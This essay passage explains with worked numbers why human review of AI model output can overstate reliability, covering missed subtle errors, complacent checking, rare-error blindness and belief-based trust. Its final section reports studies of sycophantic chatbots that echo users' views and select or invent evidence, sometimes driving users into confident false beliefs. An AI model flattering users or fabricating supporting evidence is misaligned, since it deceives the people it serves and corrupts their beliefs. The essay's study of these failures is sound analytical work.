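| Odds that a claim is right before review | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 24 to 1 |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 4.75 | 1.46 | 1.19 |
| Odds after a pass | 43 to 1 | 13 to 1 | 28.5 to 1 |
| Likelihood ratio of a rejection | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Odds after a rejection | 0.56 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 | 6 to 1 |

Model C's claims that pass review are still quite reliable, but almost entirely because the model itself is accurate, and the reviewer's approval adds little. The reviewer's rejections are also weak evidence of error. Six out of seven of the model C claims they reject are correct, so a rejection here is a reason to check the claim again rather than discard it.

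A miss rate measured on other authors' work can badly overstate what a pass is worth. Suppose only one in fifteen errors in colleagues' drafts is subtle. This reviewer, who misses 5% of obvious errors and 80% of subtle ones, then misses 10% of their colleagues' errors, and a pass has a ratio of 9.5. Applying that ratio to model B would put the odds after a pass at about 86 to 1 instead of 13 to 1.

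Even a small share of subtle errors lowers the ratio sharply. If none of a model's errors were subtle, the ratio for a pass from this reviewer would be 19. If 20% were subtle, it would be 4.75, and if all of them were, 1.19. The ratio therefore falls by a factor of four as the subtle share rises from zero to 20%, and by another factor of four as it rises from 20% to 100%.

The school arithmetic results from Zhu and colleagues show a real difference of this kind. By the same rough calculation, a pass from their reviewers multiplied the odds by about 2.3 for OLMo2 and 1.2 for DeepSeek-V3.

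For a single claim, the relevant miss rate is how often a check misses the kinds of error that claim could contain. Suppose a model cites a court case in support of an argument, and the odds are 9 to 1 that the citation is sound. Looking up the case catches every invented case but no misstatements of real ones. If half of the model's bad citations are to invented cases and half misstate real ones, finding the case doubles the odds to 18 to 1. If only a tenth are to invented cases, finding it raises the odds to just 10 to 1.

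Good writing and a passed check may also be partly the same evidence. The odds rule allows two likelihood ratios to be multiplied only if the second is calculated given the first piece of evidence. If a reviewer approved a report because it read well, a reader who trusts it more for both its prose and the approval counts the prose twice. *Plausibility as Failure* reports that its evaluators relied more on surface cues as their tasks became denser. If that is common, the overlap would be greatest for long and difficult reports.

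### Checking the easy parts

Reviewers rarely check everything. They look up a few dates, redo a sum or two and open some of the references, and if these are right, they trust the rest more. Whether that added trust is justified depends on how errors are distributed in the report.

Suppose a report contains ten claims that are easy to check and ten that are hard. Half of all such reports are good, with 2% of their claims wrong, and half are poor, with 20% wrong. Before anyone checks, a reader should expect 11% of the hard claims to be wrong.

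In the first case, a poor report is as error-prone on easy claims as on hard ones. The reviewer checks the ten easy claims and finds them all correct, which happens with 82% of good reports and 11% of poor ones, a likelihood ratio of 7.6 in favour of a good report. The expected share of errors among the unchecked hard claims then falls from 11% to about 4%. If the report's conclusion depends on all ten hard claims, the chance that they are all correct rises from 46% to 73%.

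Now suppose that the poor reports are worse only in their hard claims, and that 2% of the easy claims are wrong in good and poor reports alike. Finding ten easy claims correct is then equally likely with either kind of report, so the ratio is 1 and the expected error rate among the hard claims stays at 11%. Checking a single hard claim properly and finding it correct would give a ratio of about 1.2, which is stronger evidence than all ten easy claims together. Poor reports of this kind are the ones to worry about when a model's remaining errors are mostly subtle.

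Checking the easy claims also gives the reviewer no evidence about the other claims if the model's error rate is already known and its errors occur at random. A check on one part of a report is evidence about another part only if it helps show how good the whole report is likely to be.

Real models probably lie somewhere between the two cases. Zhou and colleagues found no range of easy questions on which models made no errors, so finding no errors in a set of easy claims does provide some evidence. That evidence is weakest for omissions, which a reviewer can miss even after confirming every sentence.

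The novelist Michael Crichton described the opposite failure, which he named "Gell-Mann amnesia" after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann. Someone reads a newspaper article on a subject they know well and finds it full of mistakes, then turns the page and believes an article on a subject they don't know. In the case where poor reports are poor throughout, finding even one mistake among the ten easy claims should raise the expected error rate in the rest from 11% to 17%, but Crichton's reader doesn't raise their estimate.

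That reader is being foolish if the two articles have something in common. They usually share editors and deadlines, so some of the distrust should carry over. If accuracy on the easy parts of a report has little to do with accuracy on the hard parts, a reviewer who approves the whole report because the easy parts were right makes the reverse mistake.

Generalising from one ability to another often works with people because related abilities tend to go together. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people*, which describes research on how people form beliefs about what models can do, gives the example of someone who may assume that a friend who is fussy about grammar is also good at constructing sentences. People likewise expect a model that handles one task well to handle a similar one. That may be true of some pairs of tasks, but somebody has to test it for the model in question.

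### How sure is sure enough?

The odds needed before acting on a claim depend on the consequences. If acting on a correct claim gains an amount G and acting on a wrong one loses L, while doing nothing costs nothing, then acting pays on average when

odds that the claim is right > L / G.

Reber and Unkelbach treat all mistakes as equally bad, so their defence of fluency needs only better than even odds. But in most decisions about reviewed work, some mistakes are worse than others.

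Suppose acting on a wrong claim does 20 times as much harm as acting on a correct one does good, so the odds that a claim is correct must be at least 20 to 1 to justify acting on it. Model A's claims start at 9 to 1 and reach 43 to 1 after passing review, so review makes them usable. Model C's claims start at 24 to 1, which is good enough without review, but a rejection lowers the odds to 6 to 1, so review is still useful for stopping some of the wrong ones. Model B's claims start at 9 to 1 and reach only 13 to 1 after a pass, so reviewing them wastes the reviewer's time, because the odds are too low to act on whether they pass or fail.

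If the stakes were lower and the threshold were 10 to 1, a pass would be enough for all three models, but at 100 to 1 it wouldn't be enough for any of them. To reach 100 to 1 from 9 to 1, a pass must have a likelihood ratio of about 11. A reviewer with a 5% false alarm rate would then have to miss no more than about 8.5% of the model's errors, and this reviewer misses 65% of model B's.

Some claims in a document need much higher odds of being correct than others before anyone relies on them. A doctor who signs an AI scribe's note approves the patient's occupation and drug allergies with the same signature. Odds of 13 to 1 may be fine for the occupation but are too low for the allergies, so the doctor needs to check those in some other way, such as by asking the patient again.

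## Why does a record of few caught errors mislead?

The value of a passed check depends partly on how often the model is right before anyone checks. People seldom know that rate for a new model, so they estimate it from experience. If a colleague has reviewed a thousand of its answers and found twenty mistakes, people might estimate an error rate of about 2%, which counts every mistake the colleague missed as a correct answer.

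### Counting successes and failures

The usual tool for learning how often something succeeds is the *beta distribution*, a curve over all possible success rates from 0 to 1. Two numbers, α and β, fix its shape. Each success adds one to α and each failure adds one to β. If both start at 1, all success rates are equally likely at the outset, and after r successes and s failures the average of the curve is

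(r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) bases a rating system for online traders on this rule. In its worked example, seven good outcomes and one bad one give a probability curve with an average of 0.8. The curve is still wide after these eight outcomes and narrows as more accumulate.

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, used the same distribution to model how a person's trust in a machine changes. In their model, each success adds a fixed amount to α and each failure adds a fixed amount to β. The amount for failures is usually larger, because most people react more strongly to them. They fitted the model to 39 people working with simulated drones that searched for threats, and it predicted their reported trust better than two older models did.

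Both systems need somebody to know how each task turned out, which Guo and Yang list among their assumptions. In their example, a household robot reminds someone of a medical appointment that the doctor has moved, and the person discovers the mistake on arriving. Jøsang and Ismail's traders report how satisfied they are, which is weaker evidence, since a buyer who hasn't noticed that a painting is a forgery will leave good feedback. Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, point out that learning reliability from outcomes assumes the final outcomes are fully reliable. Review breaks that assumption because the reviewer's verdict takes the place of the outcome.

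### Twenty caught out of a hundred

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. The reviewer catches 20 of the errors and raises no false alarms, so they record 980 successes and 20 failures. Starting from α = β = 1, they estimate the model's reliability at 981/1,002, or 97.9%, with a 95% interval from about 97% to 98.7%. The true figure is 90%. After 10,000 outputs at the same rates, the interval narrows to between 97.7% and 98.3%, so the reviewer becomes more confident in an estimate that is still about 8 percentage points too high.

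Write d for the catch rate. The reviewer records a failure with probability e·d, so the estimate settles at

1 − e·d, when it should settle at 1 − e.

False alarms lower the estimate, while misses raise it. If nobody corrects the false alarms, the estimate settles at 1 − e·d − (1 − e)·f, and a false alarm rate of 8.9% would bring this reviewer to the right answer by luck. In practice, somebody usually rechecks a rejected claim in order to fix it, which removes many of the false alarms from the count but none of the misses.

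Giving failures extra weight helps somewhat. In Guo and Yang's model, if a success adds 20 to α and a failure adds 50 to β, a person who sees every failure of a machine that succeeds 90% of the time ends up trusting it at 78%, which is too low. If they see only a fifth of the failures and count the rest as successes, their trust settles at 95%, which is too high. To end up at 90%, they would have to weigh each failure about 5.4 times as heavily as each success. But with that weighting, someone who caught every error of a model that is right 98% of the time would also trust it at only 90%.

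Comparing models by their records of caught errors can give the wrong result, as the invented models A, B and C show. The table covers the case where a second check has already removed the false alarms.

| Per 1,000 claims | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 80 | 35 | 8 |
| Reliability estimated from the record | 92.0% | 96.5% | 99.2% |
| True reliability before review | 90% | 90% | 96% |
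| Wrong claims accepted | 20 | 65 | 32 |

Someone choosing by the record of caught errors would prefer B to A, though the two are equally accurate and the reviewer misses more than three times as many of B's errors. They would be right that C is the most accurate, but would estimate its error rate at a fifth of the true figure.

### One record, many explanations

Twenty caught errors in a thousand outputs could come from a model that is wrong 2% of the time and a reviewer who catches every error. They could also come from a model that is wrong 10% of the time and a reviewer who catches a fifth of its errors, or a model that is wrong 20% of the time and a reviewer who catches a tenth. In each case, the model's error rate (e) multiplied by the fraction of errors the reviewer catches (d) is 2%.

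The repair is to stop treating acceptance as success and to estimate e and d together. The reviewer starts with a *joint prior*, a statement of how plausible each combination of error rate and catch rate is before any data arrives. After k caught errors in n outputs, again with no false alarms, the updated plausibility of each combination is proportional to

prior(e, d) × (e·d)ᵏ × (1 − e·d)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

In this formula, the data bear only on the product e·d. Any two combinations of e and d with the same product therefore predict every possible record equally well, so no record, however long, can change their relative plausibility from what it was under the prior.

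Here, people who start with different opinions don't converge as they see more data, though they ordinarily would. Suppose three people think the reviewer catches either 80% or 20% of errors, but disagree about which is more likely. All three start out treating every error rate as equally plausible, and all see the reviewer catch errors in 2% of the model's outputs.

| Initial probability that the reviewer catches 80% | Estimated error rate after 1,000 outputs | After 10,000 outputs | In the limit |
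|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| 90% | 5.0% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 99% | 2.9% | 2.8% | 2.8% |

The record changes their views a little at first. The first person's confidence in the reviewer falls from 50% to 20%, because they think high error rates are quite possible and so find it suspicious that few errors were caught. Someone who expected the model to be excellent would have become more confident in the reviewer. Once the data have established the product, further outputs change almost nothing, and the three still disagree about the error rate by a factor of three.

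Outside evidence of either the model's error rate or the reviewers' catch rate can show whether reviewers caught few errors because the model made few or because they missed many. If a benchmark of similar tasks shows that the model is wrong 10% of the time, and reviewers reject 2% of its output as wrong, they are catching a fifth of the errors. Checking accepted claims against ground truth can measure the catch rate directly.

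A record with no caught errors has the same weakness. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates that an auditor who catches every fault would have to find none in 352 consecutive drafts to conclude, with 95% confidence, that a model's error rate is below about 0.85%. An auditor who catches only a fifth of the faults would need nearly 1,800 drafts, and if nobody knows what share the auditor catches, no number of drafts is enough.

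### When trust reduces checking

So far we have assumed that the catch rate is fixed. In practice, people check less carefully when they expect fewer mistakes, so a reviewer who comes to trust the model tends to catch a smaller share of its errors, and fewer errors enter the record.

Lijo's paper contains a model of that choice. The longer somebody checks a draft, the likelier they are to find an error that is there, with diminishing returns. A sensible worker stops when another minute of checking costs more than it saves, which gives a catch rate of

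d = 1 − t/b,

where b is the error rate the worker believes in and t is the threshold below which checking isn't worth the time. In Lijo's example it takes 5 minutes on average to find an error, 10 to repair it and 600 to deal with it if it escapes, so t is 5/(600 − 10), or 0.85%. A worker whose belief is correct then lets through errors in 0.85% of drafts whatever the model's error rate, as long as that rate is above the threshold. A better model saves them time but doesn't make their output cleaner. A worker who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are lets through ten times as many, provided the true error rate is high enough that they still check at all.

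The belief is given in this model. Suppose instead that the worker forms it from the record, judging each batch by the errors caught in the one before. (Jøsang and Ismail's system similarly uses a forgetting factor, which gives old feedback less weight in case a trader's behaviour has changed.) The table follows a language model that is wrong 3% of the time and a worker who starts out knowing that rate.

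| Batch | Believed error rate | Minutes of checking per draft | Errors caught per 1,000 | Errors missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 6.3 | 21.5 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 1.8% | 3.8 | 16.0 | 14.0 |
| 5 | 1.4% | 2.6 | 12.0 | 18.0 |
| 7 | 0.9% | 0.2 | 1.2 | 28.8 |
| 8 | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 30 |

By the eighth batch the worker has stopped checking. The model hasn't improved at all, yet its record is now perfect.

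If the model is wrong 10% of the time, the worker keeps checking. Their estimate of the error rate settles at about 9%, and they continue to catch nine errors in ten. Checking collapses only when the true error rate is below four times the threshold, which works out to 3.4% in this example, so the more accurate model ends up unchecked. If errors take twice as long to find, that limit rises to 6.8%. Real people have longer memories than this worker, which would slow the decline in checking, and a single serious missed error might stop it.

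Lijo used an AI reviewer to test one step of the mechanism, how belief about the error rate affects checking. The reviewer checked AI-written briefs, each containing nine figures, against company filings. When told that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of its true rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and passed a wrong one in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The experiment used one model with explicit costs in its instructions, and the model's checking was nearly all-or-nothing, so the results don't measure how people behave.

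Research on older kinds of automation provides some evidence for people too. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had participants supervise a process with an aid that identified faults, and varied how long participants used the aid before it failed. Failures changed participants' trust and complacency more than correct recommendations did. Seeing failures therefore seems important for limiting complacency, and reviewers rarely see them when a model's errors go unnoticed.

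### Rare errors are easier to miss

A reviewer may catch a smaller share of errors when there are fewer of them, even if they try just as hard. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. It is best known from visual search, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues drew attention to it in 2005 with *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. In later experiments, miss rates have risen from about 10% to 30–40% when researchers made the target rarer and changed nothing else. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) found that detection falls roughly with the logarithm of a target's frequency and is extremely poor for the rarest items.

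*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people could still tell them from other items about as well, but they wanted much more evidence before reporting one. For instance, a reviewer with a d′ of 2.5 might catch 90% of errors while wrongly flagging 11% of correct claims. If errors become rare and the reviewer grows reluctant to object, the same reviewer, with the same d′, might catch 65% of errors and wrongly flag under 2% of correct claims. The likelihood ratio of a pass (how many times as likely a correct claim is to pass as an incorrect one) would fall from about 9 to 2.8.

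Suppose a reviewer catches fewer errors because the model's error rate has dropped from 10% to 2%. In 1,000 outputs, the reviewer used to catch 90 of 100 errors and now catches 13 of 20, so the record looks about seven times better. But the number of errors the reviewer misses has only fallen from 10 to 7.

The effect may be weaker in ordinary review than in the laboratory. Caruso and colleagues found that it was larger when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right, probably because people who are repeatedly told that "nothing there" was correct come to expect nothing. Reviewers of a model's output often get no such feedback. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead count more things as targets when targets become rarer, so a reviewer might start objecting to trivial problems. The smaller studies in their analysis also tended to report larger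 effects, which may be a sign of selective publication.

But the effect has appeared in a hospital. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a breast-screening service's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where cancer was common. Radiologists missed a much larger share of the cancers during normal work than in that session. Reading a report for mistakes is a different task from scanning an image, though, so these numbers shouldn't be applied to it.

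### Skill that nobody uses

Reviewers can lose skill if automated tools do most of the checking. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation that pays to keep its staff in practice and has an automated checker that sometimes breaks down. A better checker reduces the benefit of extra human skill while the checker is working, so the organisation spends less on practice.

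In the paper's numerical illustration, an organisation with a weak checker detects 86.8% of errors in normal operation and 75.0% when the checker first fails. One with a strong checker detects 99.3% in normal operation but only 21.5% when the checker first fails. The gap shrinks to 6 percentage points within ten periods because retraining begins at once. Reviewers can also raise detection immediately from 21.5% to 50.6% by being more suspicious and accepting false alarms on 20% of correct work instead of 5%. The organisation in the model foresees all of this and isn't careless, but its performance figures contain no warning before the failure.

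These numbers come from chosen parameters. The closest real observation that Gan and Gan cite is from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. After hospitals introduced AI assistance, doctors found adenomas in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it, down from 28.4% before. That study was observational, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' effort could explain part of the fall. In another study, of 126 airline pilots, recent flying was a better predictor of how well they handled a manual approach than total flying experience, which is consistent with the idea that such skills need regular use.

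### Which mistakes change people's minds?

The beta distribution counts every caught error equally, but people may care which errors they see. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson tested this in *Automation Failures on Tasks Easily Performed by Humans Undermine Trust in Automated Aids* (2006). Participants searched for targets with an automated aid that made mistakes. Those whose aid made some of its mistakes on trials that people found easy trusted it less and disagreed with it more, including on difficult trials, and performed worse overall than those whose aid failed only on difficult trials.

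If people react to language models in the same way, removing a model's obvious errors will raise their trust in its answers to hard questions, whether or not those answers have improved.

A recent experiment with generative AI did not clearly reproduce the result. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a task that paid 50 cents if it succeeded. Bids fell as the number of failures rose, averaging 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. They averaged 23 cents when the failures were on simple diagrams and 25 when they were on complex ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Both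 experiments suggest that people will look favorably on a model with few visible errors.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how far people generalise from one answer to another. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The survey produced 18,972 such examples from 79 kinds of task. For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. A language model trained on the survey predicted a change of belief 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

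A reviewer who misses an error therefore loses a warning that would have been fairly likely to change their mind, and may also gain confidence from what looks like another correct answer. That confidence can be misplaced even when the first answer was right. In one of Vafa and colleagues' examples, people who saw Llama-2 70B solve a problem about saving and spending became more confident that it could do a piece of basic arithmetic, which it then got wrong.

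Vafa and colleagues also scored eight models on how well people's predicted beliefs about each model matched what it could do. GPT-4 scored best when right and wrong answers counted equally, but worst when wrong answers counted so heavily that a user would need to be 99% sure the model was right before relying on it. They conclude that larger models can induce false confidence. However, the scores in that high-stakes case ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, and all the models are now old.

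People find large differences between a model's abilities the hardest to learn. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that participants expected an AI agent's abilities to be closely related, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. Someone who expects this will treat a good record on easy work as evidence that the model does hard work well.

### But don't people trust AI too little?

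Much of the research on trust in machines suggests that people trust them too little. People often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a small mistake, and judge it more harshly than they would a human adviser, which is called *algorithm aversion*. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites experiments from 2015 in which people avoided an algorithmic forecaster after watching it work, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. It also cites studies from 2019, with more than 56,000 participants in the field, in which consumers discounted algorithmic advice on tasks they considered subjective. In Guo and Yang's data, four of the 39 participants reported almost no trust in the drones throughout. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists can give a machine's predictions too little weight.

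Some of this distrust depends on seeing the machine fail. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), each failure lowered trust more than each success raised it, even when the automation failed in 12 of 40 trials. But people can only react that way to failures they notice. The same person may give up on a model that makes one silly mistake and rely too much on another whose mistakes look sensible, and an average over both models would not reveal either problem.

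Distrust that doesn't depend on seeing failures, such as a general dislike of machine advice, could offset the trust created by a flattering record. But it would reduce trust equally in a model whose errors reviewers miss and in one that rarely makes any, so it wouldn't help people choose between them, and they would lose the benefit of the good one.

In Lijo's model, the two mistakes also waste different amounts of time. With the figures from the example, and a language model that is wrong often enough to need checking either way, believing that errors are ten times rarer than they are adds 33.5 minutes per task, including the time spent dealing with escaped errors. Believing that they are ten times more common adds 7 minutes, because the worker checks for about 11.5 minutes longer but saves some of that time when fewer errors escape.

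## What happens when the reviewer's own beliefs are the test?

Reviewers seldom know for certain whether a claim is true when they accept it. They often accept it because it fits what they already believe, and that fit also makes them trust the model a little more on its next claim.

Von Sydow and colleagues call it *belief-based* updating of trust when a learner judges a source by comparing its reports with their own opinion. The alternative is *outcome-based* updating, which compares the reports with what turned out to be true. If a stranger tells you that the Earth is flat, you may become very slightly less sure that it is round, but mostly you conclude that the stranger is unreliable. Most review of a model's output has to be belief-based, because a reviewer who already knew the outcome would have little need to review the claim. People seem to revise their trust in roughly this way.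 Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested one formal version of the idea on volunteers and found support for it.

### One step of the calculation

The best-known model of belief-based updating comes from the philosopher Erik Olsson, who developed it with Staffan Angere. Olsson (2013), in *A Bayesian Simulation Model of Group Deliberation and Polarization*, uses it to study how groups argue. A source either asserts or denies a statement h. Its reliability x is the probability that it reports the truth, so a source with x = 1 is always right, one with x = 0.5 might as well toss a coin, and one with x = 0 is always wrong. The reviewer gives h a probability P and has a curve τ(x) over the possible reliabilities, with average M. When the source asserts h, both change:

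new P = M·P / (M·P + (1 − M)(1 − P))

new τ(x) = τ(x) · (x·P + (1 − x)(1 − P)) / (M·P + (1 − M)(1 − P)).

The first equation is Bayes' rule, with the reviewer's average trust replacing the source's unknown reliability. The second gives more weight to reliabilities that would have made the report more likely, given the reviewer's belief about h. If the source denies h, M and 1 − M switch places in the first equation, and P and 1 − P switch places on the right-hand side of the second.

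Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure of h. Their trust in a source follows a beta distribution with α = 2 and β = 1, which has an average of 0.667. If the source agrees with them, their belief in h rises to 94.7% and their trust rises to 0.737. If it disagrees, their belief falls to 81.8% and their trust falls to 0.545.

Someone who could see the outcome would raise their trust to 0.75 after a correct report and lower it to 0.5 after a wrong one. The belief-based reviewer's trust falls between those two values, and its position depends on how likely they now think it is that the source was right. After agreement that probability is 94.7%, so their trust is 94.7% of the way from 0.5 to 0.75. After disagreement the probability is 18.2%.

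None of these numbers depends on whether h is true. In *Trust and the Value of Overconfidence*, Vallinder and Olsson (2014) prove that trust rises whenever the reviewer already thought the message more likely to be true than false, falls whenever they thought the opposite, and stays the same if they were undecided. A reviewer's trust in a model therefore comes entirely from questions on which they already had an opinion, though they need it most on questions where they had none.

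### A model that shares the reviewer's mistakes

Olsson's model concerns one statement, but the trust equation also works for a series of separate questions. Suppose a reviewer answers many yes-or-no questions with confidence c in each answer, and the model agrees with them on a share a of the questions. Their estimate of its reliability then settles at

(a − (1 − c)) / (2c − 1),

or at 100% if the formula gives more than that. The table applies this to three invented models and a reviewer who is right on 80% of the questions. In one column the reviewer is overconfident, and in the other their confidence matches their accuracy.

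| Model | True reliability | Agreement with the reviewer | Estimate if the reviewer feels 90% sure | Estimate if the reviewer feels 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 80% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Makes exactly the reviewer's mistakes | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Makes as many mistakes, unrelated to the reviewer's | 80% | 68% | 72.5% | 80% |

The overconfident reviewer trusts the model that shares their mistakes more than the one that makes none. If they accept whatever matches their own answer, they also miss all of its errors. A reviewer with well-judged confidence judges the other two models correctly but still misjudges the one that shares their mistakes.

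That reviewer could notice a problem, because they expect to be wrong on a fifth of the questions. Even a perfect model should contradict them that often, so one that never does is suspicious. But Olsson's equations let sources differ only in how reliable they are, so they can't represent a source whose errors tend to match the reviewer's own. A model could come to share its reviewers' mistakes by learning from text that contains common misconceptions, or by being trained for the approval of people who hold them.

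### Five true messages

Belief-based updating can also go wrong when a source repeatedly gives the right answer. Olsson describes a "vicious circle" in which someone starts out doubting a correct answer that their own enquiries always give. They come to distrust the enquiries and end up more confident that the answer is false.

Suppose a reviewer gives the truth a probability of only 10% and starts with the same trust of 0.667. A source that is always right then tells them the truth five times, each time with a new, independent argument.

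| Messages so far | Belief in the truth, updating step by step | Trust in the source | Belief in the truth, weighing all messages together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.67 | 10% |
| 1 | 18% | 0.55 | 18% |
| 2 | 21% | 0.47 | 25% |
| 3 | 19% | 0.41 | 31% |
| 4 | 14% | 0.36 | 36% |
| 5 | 8% | 0.31 | 40% |

After two messages, the reviewer's trust in the source has fallen below 0.5. From then on, they treat the source as usually wrong, so each further true message makes them believe the truth less.

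This failure comes from the shortcut of updating step by step. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) explain in *Formal models of source reliability* that after the first message, the reviewer's opinions about the statement and about the source depend on each other, since the statement is probably true if the source is good. The shortcut keeps both opinions but loses the connection between them. A reviewer who weighed all the messages together would give five matching ones a likelihood ratio of 6, which raises a 10% probability to 40%.

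Merdes and colleagues doubt that real people could do this, since they would have to remember every past report and redo the calculation each time. They also object that the result depends permanently on the initial level of trust. If the reviewer had started with α = 1 and β = 2, expecting the source to be wrong two times in three, the same five true messages would have a ratio of 1/6.

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a simpler model in 2003, in which a source is either always right or answers at random. If the reviewer thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the source is always right, and random answers are right half the time, they expect it to be right two times in three, as before. The first step then gives the same numbers as Olsson's model. But the reviewer's trust can never fall below 50%, so five true messages don't turn them against the truth. If they update step by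 step, they start ignoring the messages, and their belief stalls at about 23%.

### Does adjusting trust help?

*How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) used simulations to compare ways of judging the quality of evidence. In the runs that Merdes and colleagues describe, each agent received ten reports about one hypothesis from a single source. Some agents used Olsson's equations to update both their belief in the hypothesis and their trust in the source, while others kept their trust fixed at 0.66. The researchers varied the source's true reliability from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, ran each setting 1,000 times, and scored each agent by how far its final belief was from the truth.

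Agents that adjusted their trust in the source did about as well as agents that didn't. They did slightly worse when the source was clearly better than chance. When it was worse than chance, both kinds did badly, although Olsson's equations can represent a source that is usually wrong. An agent that starts out mildly trusting such a source accepts the first reports as true, then treats similar later reports as confirmation. Merdes and colleagues repeated the test with Bovens and Hartmann's model, updated step by step, and got almost the same results as with Olsson's.

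Some agents knew how often hypotheses of the kind in question were true. With that knowledge, trust-updating agents did noticeably better than fixed-trust ones against sources that were usually wrong, though they still made large errors in many settings. When sources were very reliable and hypotheses were nearly always true or nearly always false, trust-updating agents did worse than fixed-trust ones, and worse than they had without the knowledge. Their expectations were so strong that they virtually ignored the reports.

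An expert reviewer with strong opinions is in a similar position, and may learn least from a good model in the rare cases where the usual answer is wrong. But the simulations apply best to a long exchange about a single question, and most reviewers see many different claims. The simulations also suggest that someone who has a measured reliability figure for a source loses little by sticking to that figure.

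Groups of reviewers may not correct the problem. When von Sydow and colleagues simulated 50 agents exchanging views, the agents that adjusted their trust learned faster at first than those that didn't. But some groups split into lasting camps, each treating the other's messages as evidence for its own view.

### When is fit a fair test?

Doubting a source because it says something implausible is often sensible. In *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust*, Noor and Yang (2026) give the example of an email in which a work acquaintance asks for money, a request so improbable that the reader should start to suspect a scam. They show that someone who follows Bayes' rule, but is unsure whether a source is what it appears to be, will adjust their trust according to how well each possibility explains the message. This produces a form of confirmation bias without any error of reasoning. In *Coherence,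 Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, Bovens and Hartmann argue that the better a new claim fits what someone already believes, the less reliable its source needs to be for them to accept it.

For this to work, the reviewer's confidence has to match their accuracy, and the source's mistakes must be unrelated to the reviewer's, as the last column of the table of three models shows. A chemist checking a model's account of basic chemistry probably meets the first condition. The second is harder to verify, since the chemist would need to know which of their own beliefs are mistaken.

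### Models that agree with the user

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with what the user believes, which breaks the second condition. Suppose a reviewer mentions their view when asking a question. A frank model that is right 90% of the time will agree with them in 90% of the cases where they are right and 10% of the cases where they are wrong, so its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 9. If the model instead repeats the reviewer's view 60% of the time and answers frankly otherwise, it will agree in 96% of the cases where they are right and 64% of the cases where they are wrong, and the ratio falls to 1.5.

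When a flattering model disagrees with a reviewer, its answer is as informative as a frank model's, because flattery never leads it to disagree. A reviewer who trusts the model more when it agrees with them and less when it disagrees is doing the opposite of what they should. Reviewers can avoid much of the problem by asking the question without revealing which answer they prefer.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated long conversations between a user and a chatbot. In each round, the user states an opinion on a yes-or-no question, choosing each side with the probability they currently give it. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. With probability π, it flatters the user by reporting whatever best supports the opinion they just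 stated, even if it has to invent evidence. Otherwise, it reports one of the two pieces at random. The user then updates their belief by Bayes' rule. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 measurement by Fanous and colleagues that puts π at 50% to 70% for the leading models of the time.

The chatbot isn't trying to convince the user of anything in particular, but its replies can still keep reinforcing a false belief. A naive user, who assumes that the chatbot never flatters, goes from 50% belief in the truth to 40% after one misleading reply. If π is 80%, most replies favour the falsehood once belief in the truth drops below 47.5%. Each of those replies makes the user more likely to state the false opinion next time, so the chatbot becomes more likely to support it again. The user is 99% sure of the falsehood once misleading replies outnumber true ones by 12.

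Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π and counted how many users ever became that sure. Hardly any did when the chatbot never flattered, but half did when it always flattered. Even at π = 10%, the rate was significantly above the baseline. A chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, also misled users, but less often.

Preventing the chatbot from inventing evidence reduced the problem but didn't remove it. If the user leans towards the falsehood, at least one of the two true pieces of evidence supports it 64% of the time, and a sycophantic chatbot can choose that piece.

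An "informed" user, who knows that the chatbot may flatter and tries to work out how often, did much better. These users were still misled more often than the baseline when π was between 10% and 50%. Above 50%, the flattery became easy to detect and they were misled less often. A chatbot restricted to true evidence misled them more than one that could invent evidence, probably because selection is harder to detect than invention.

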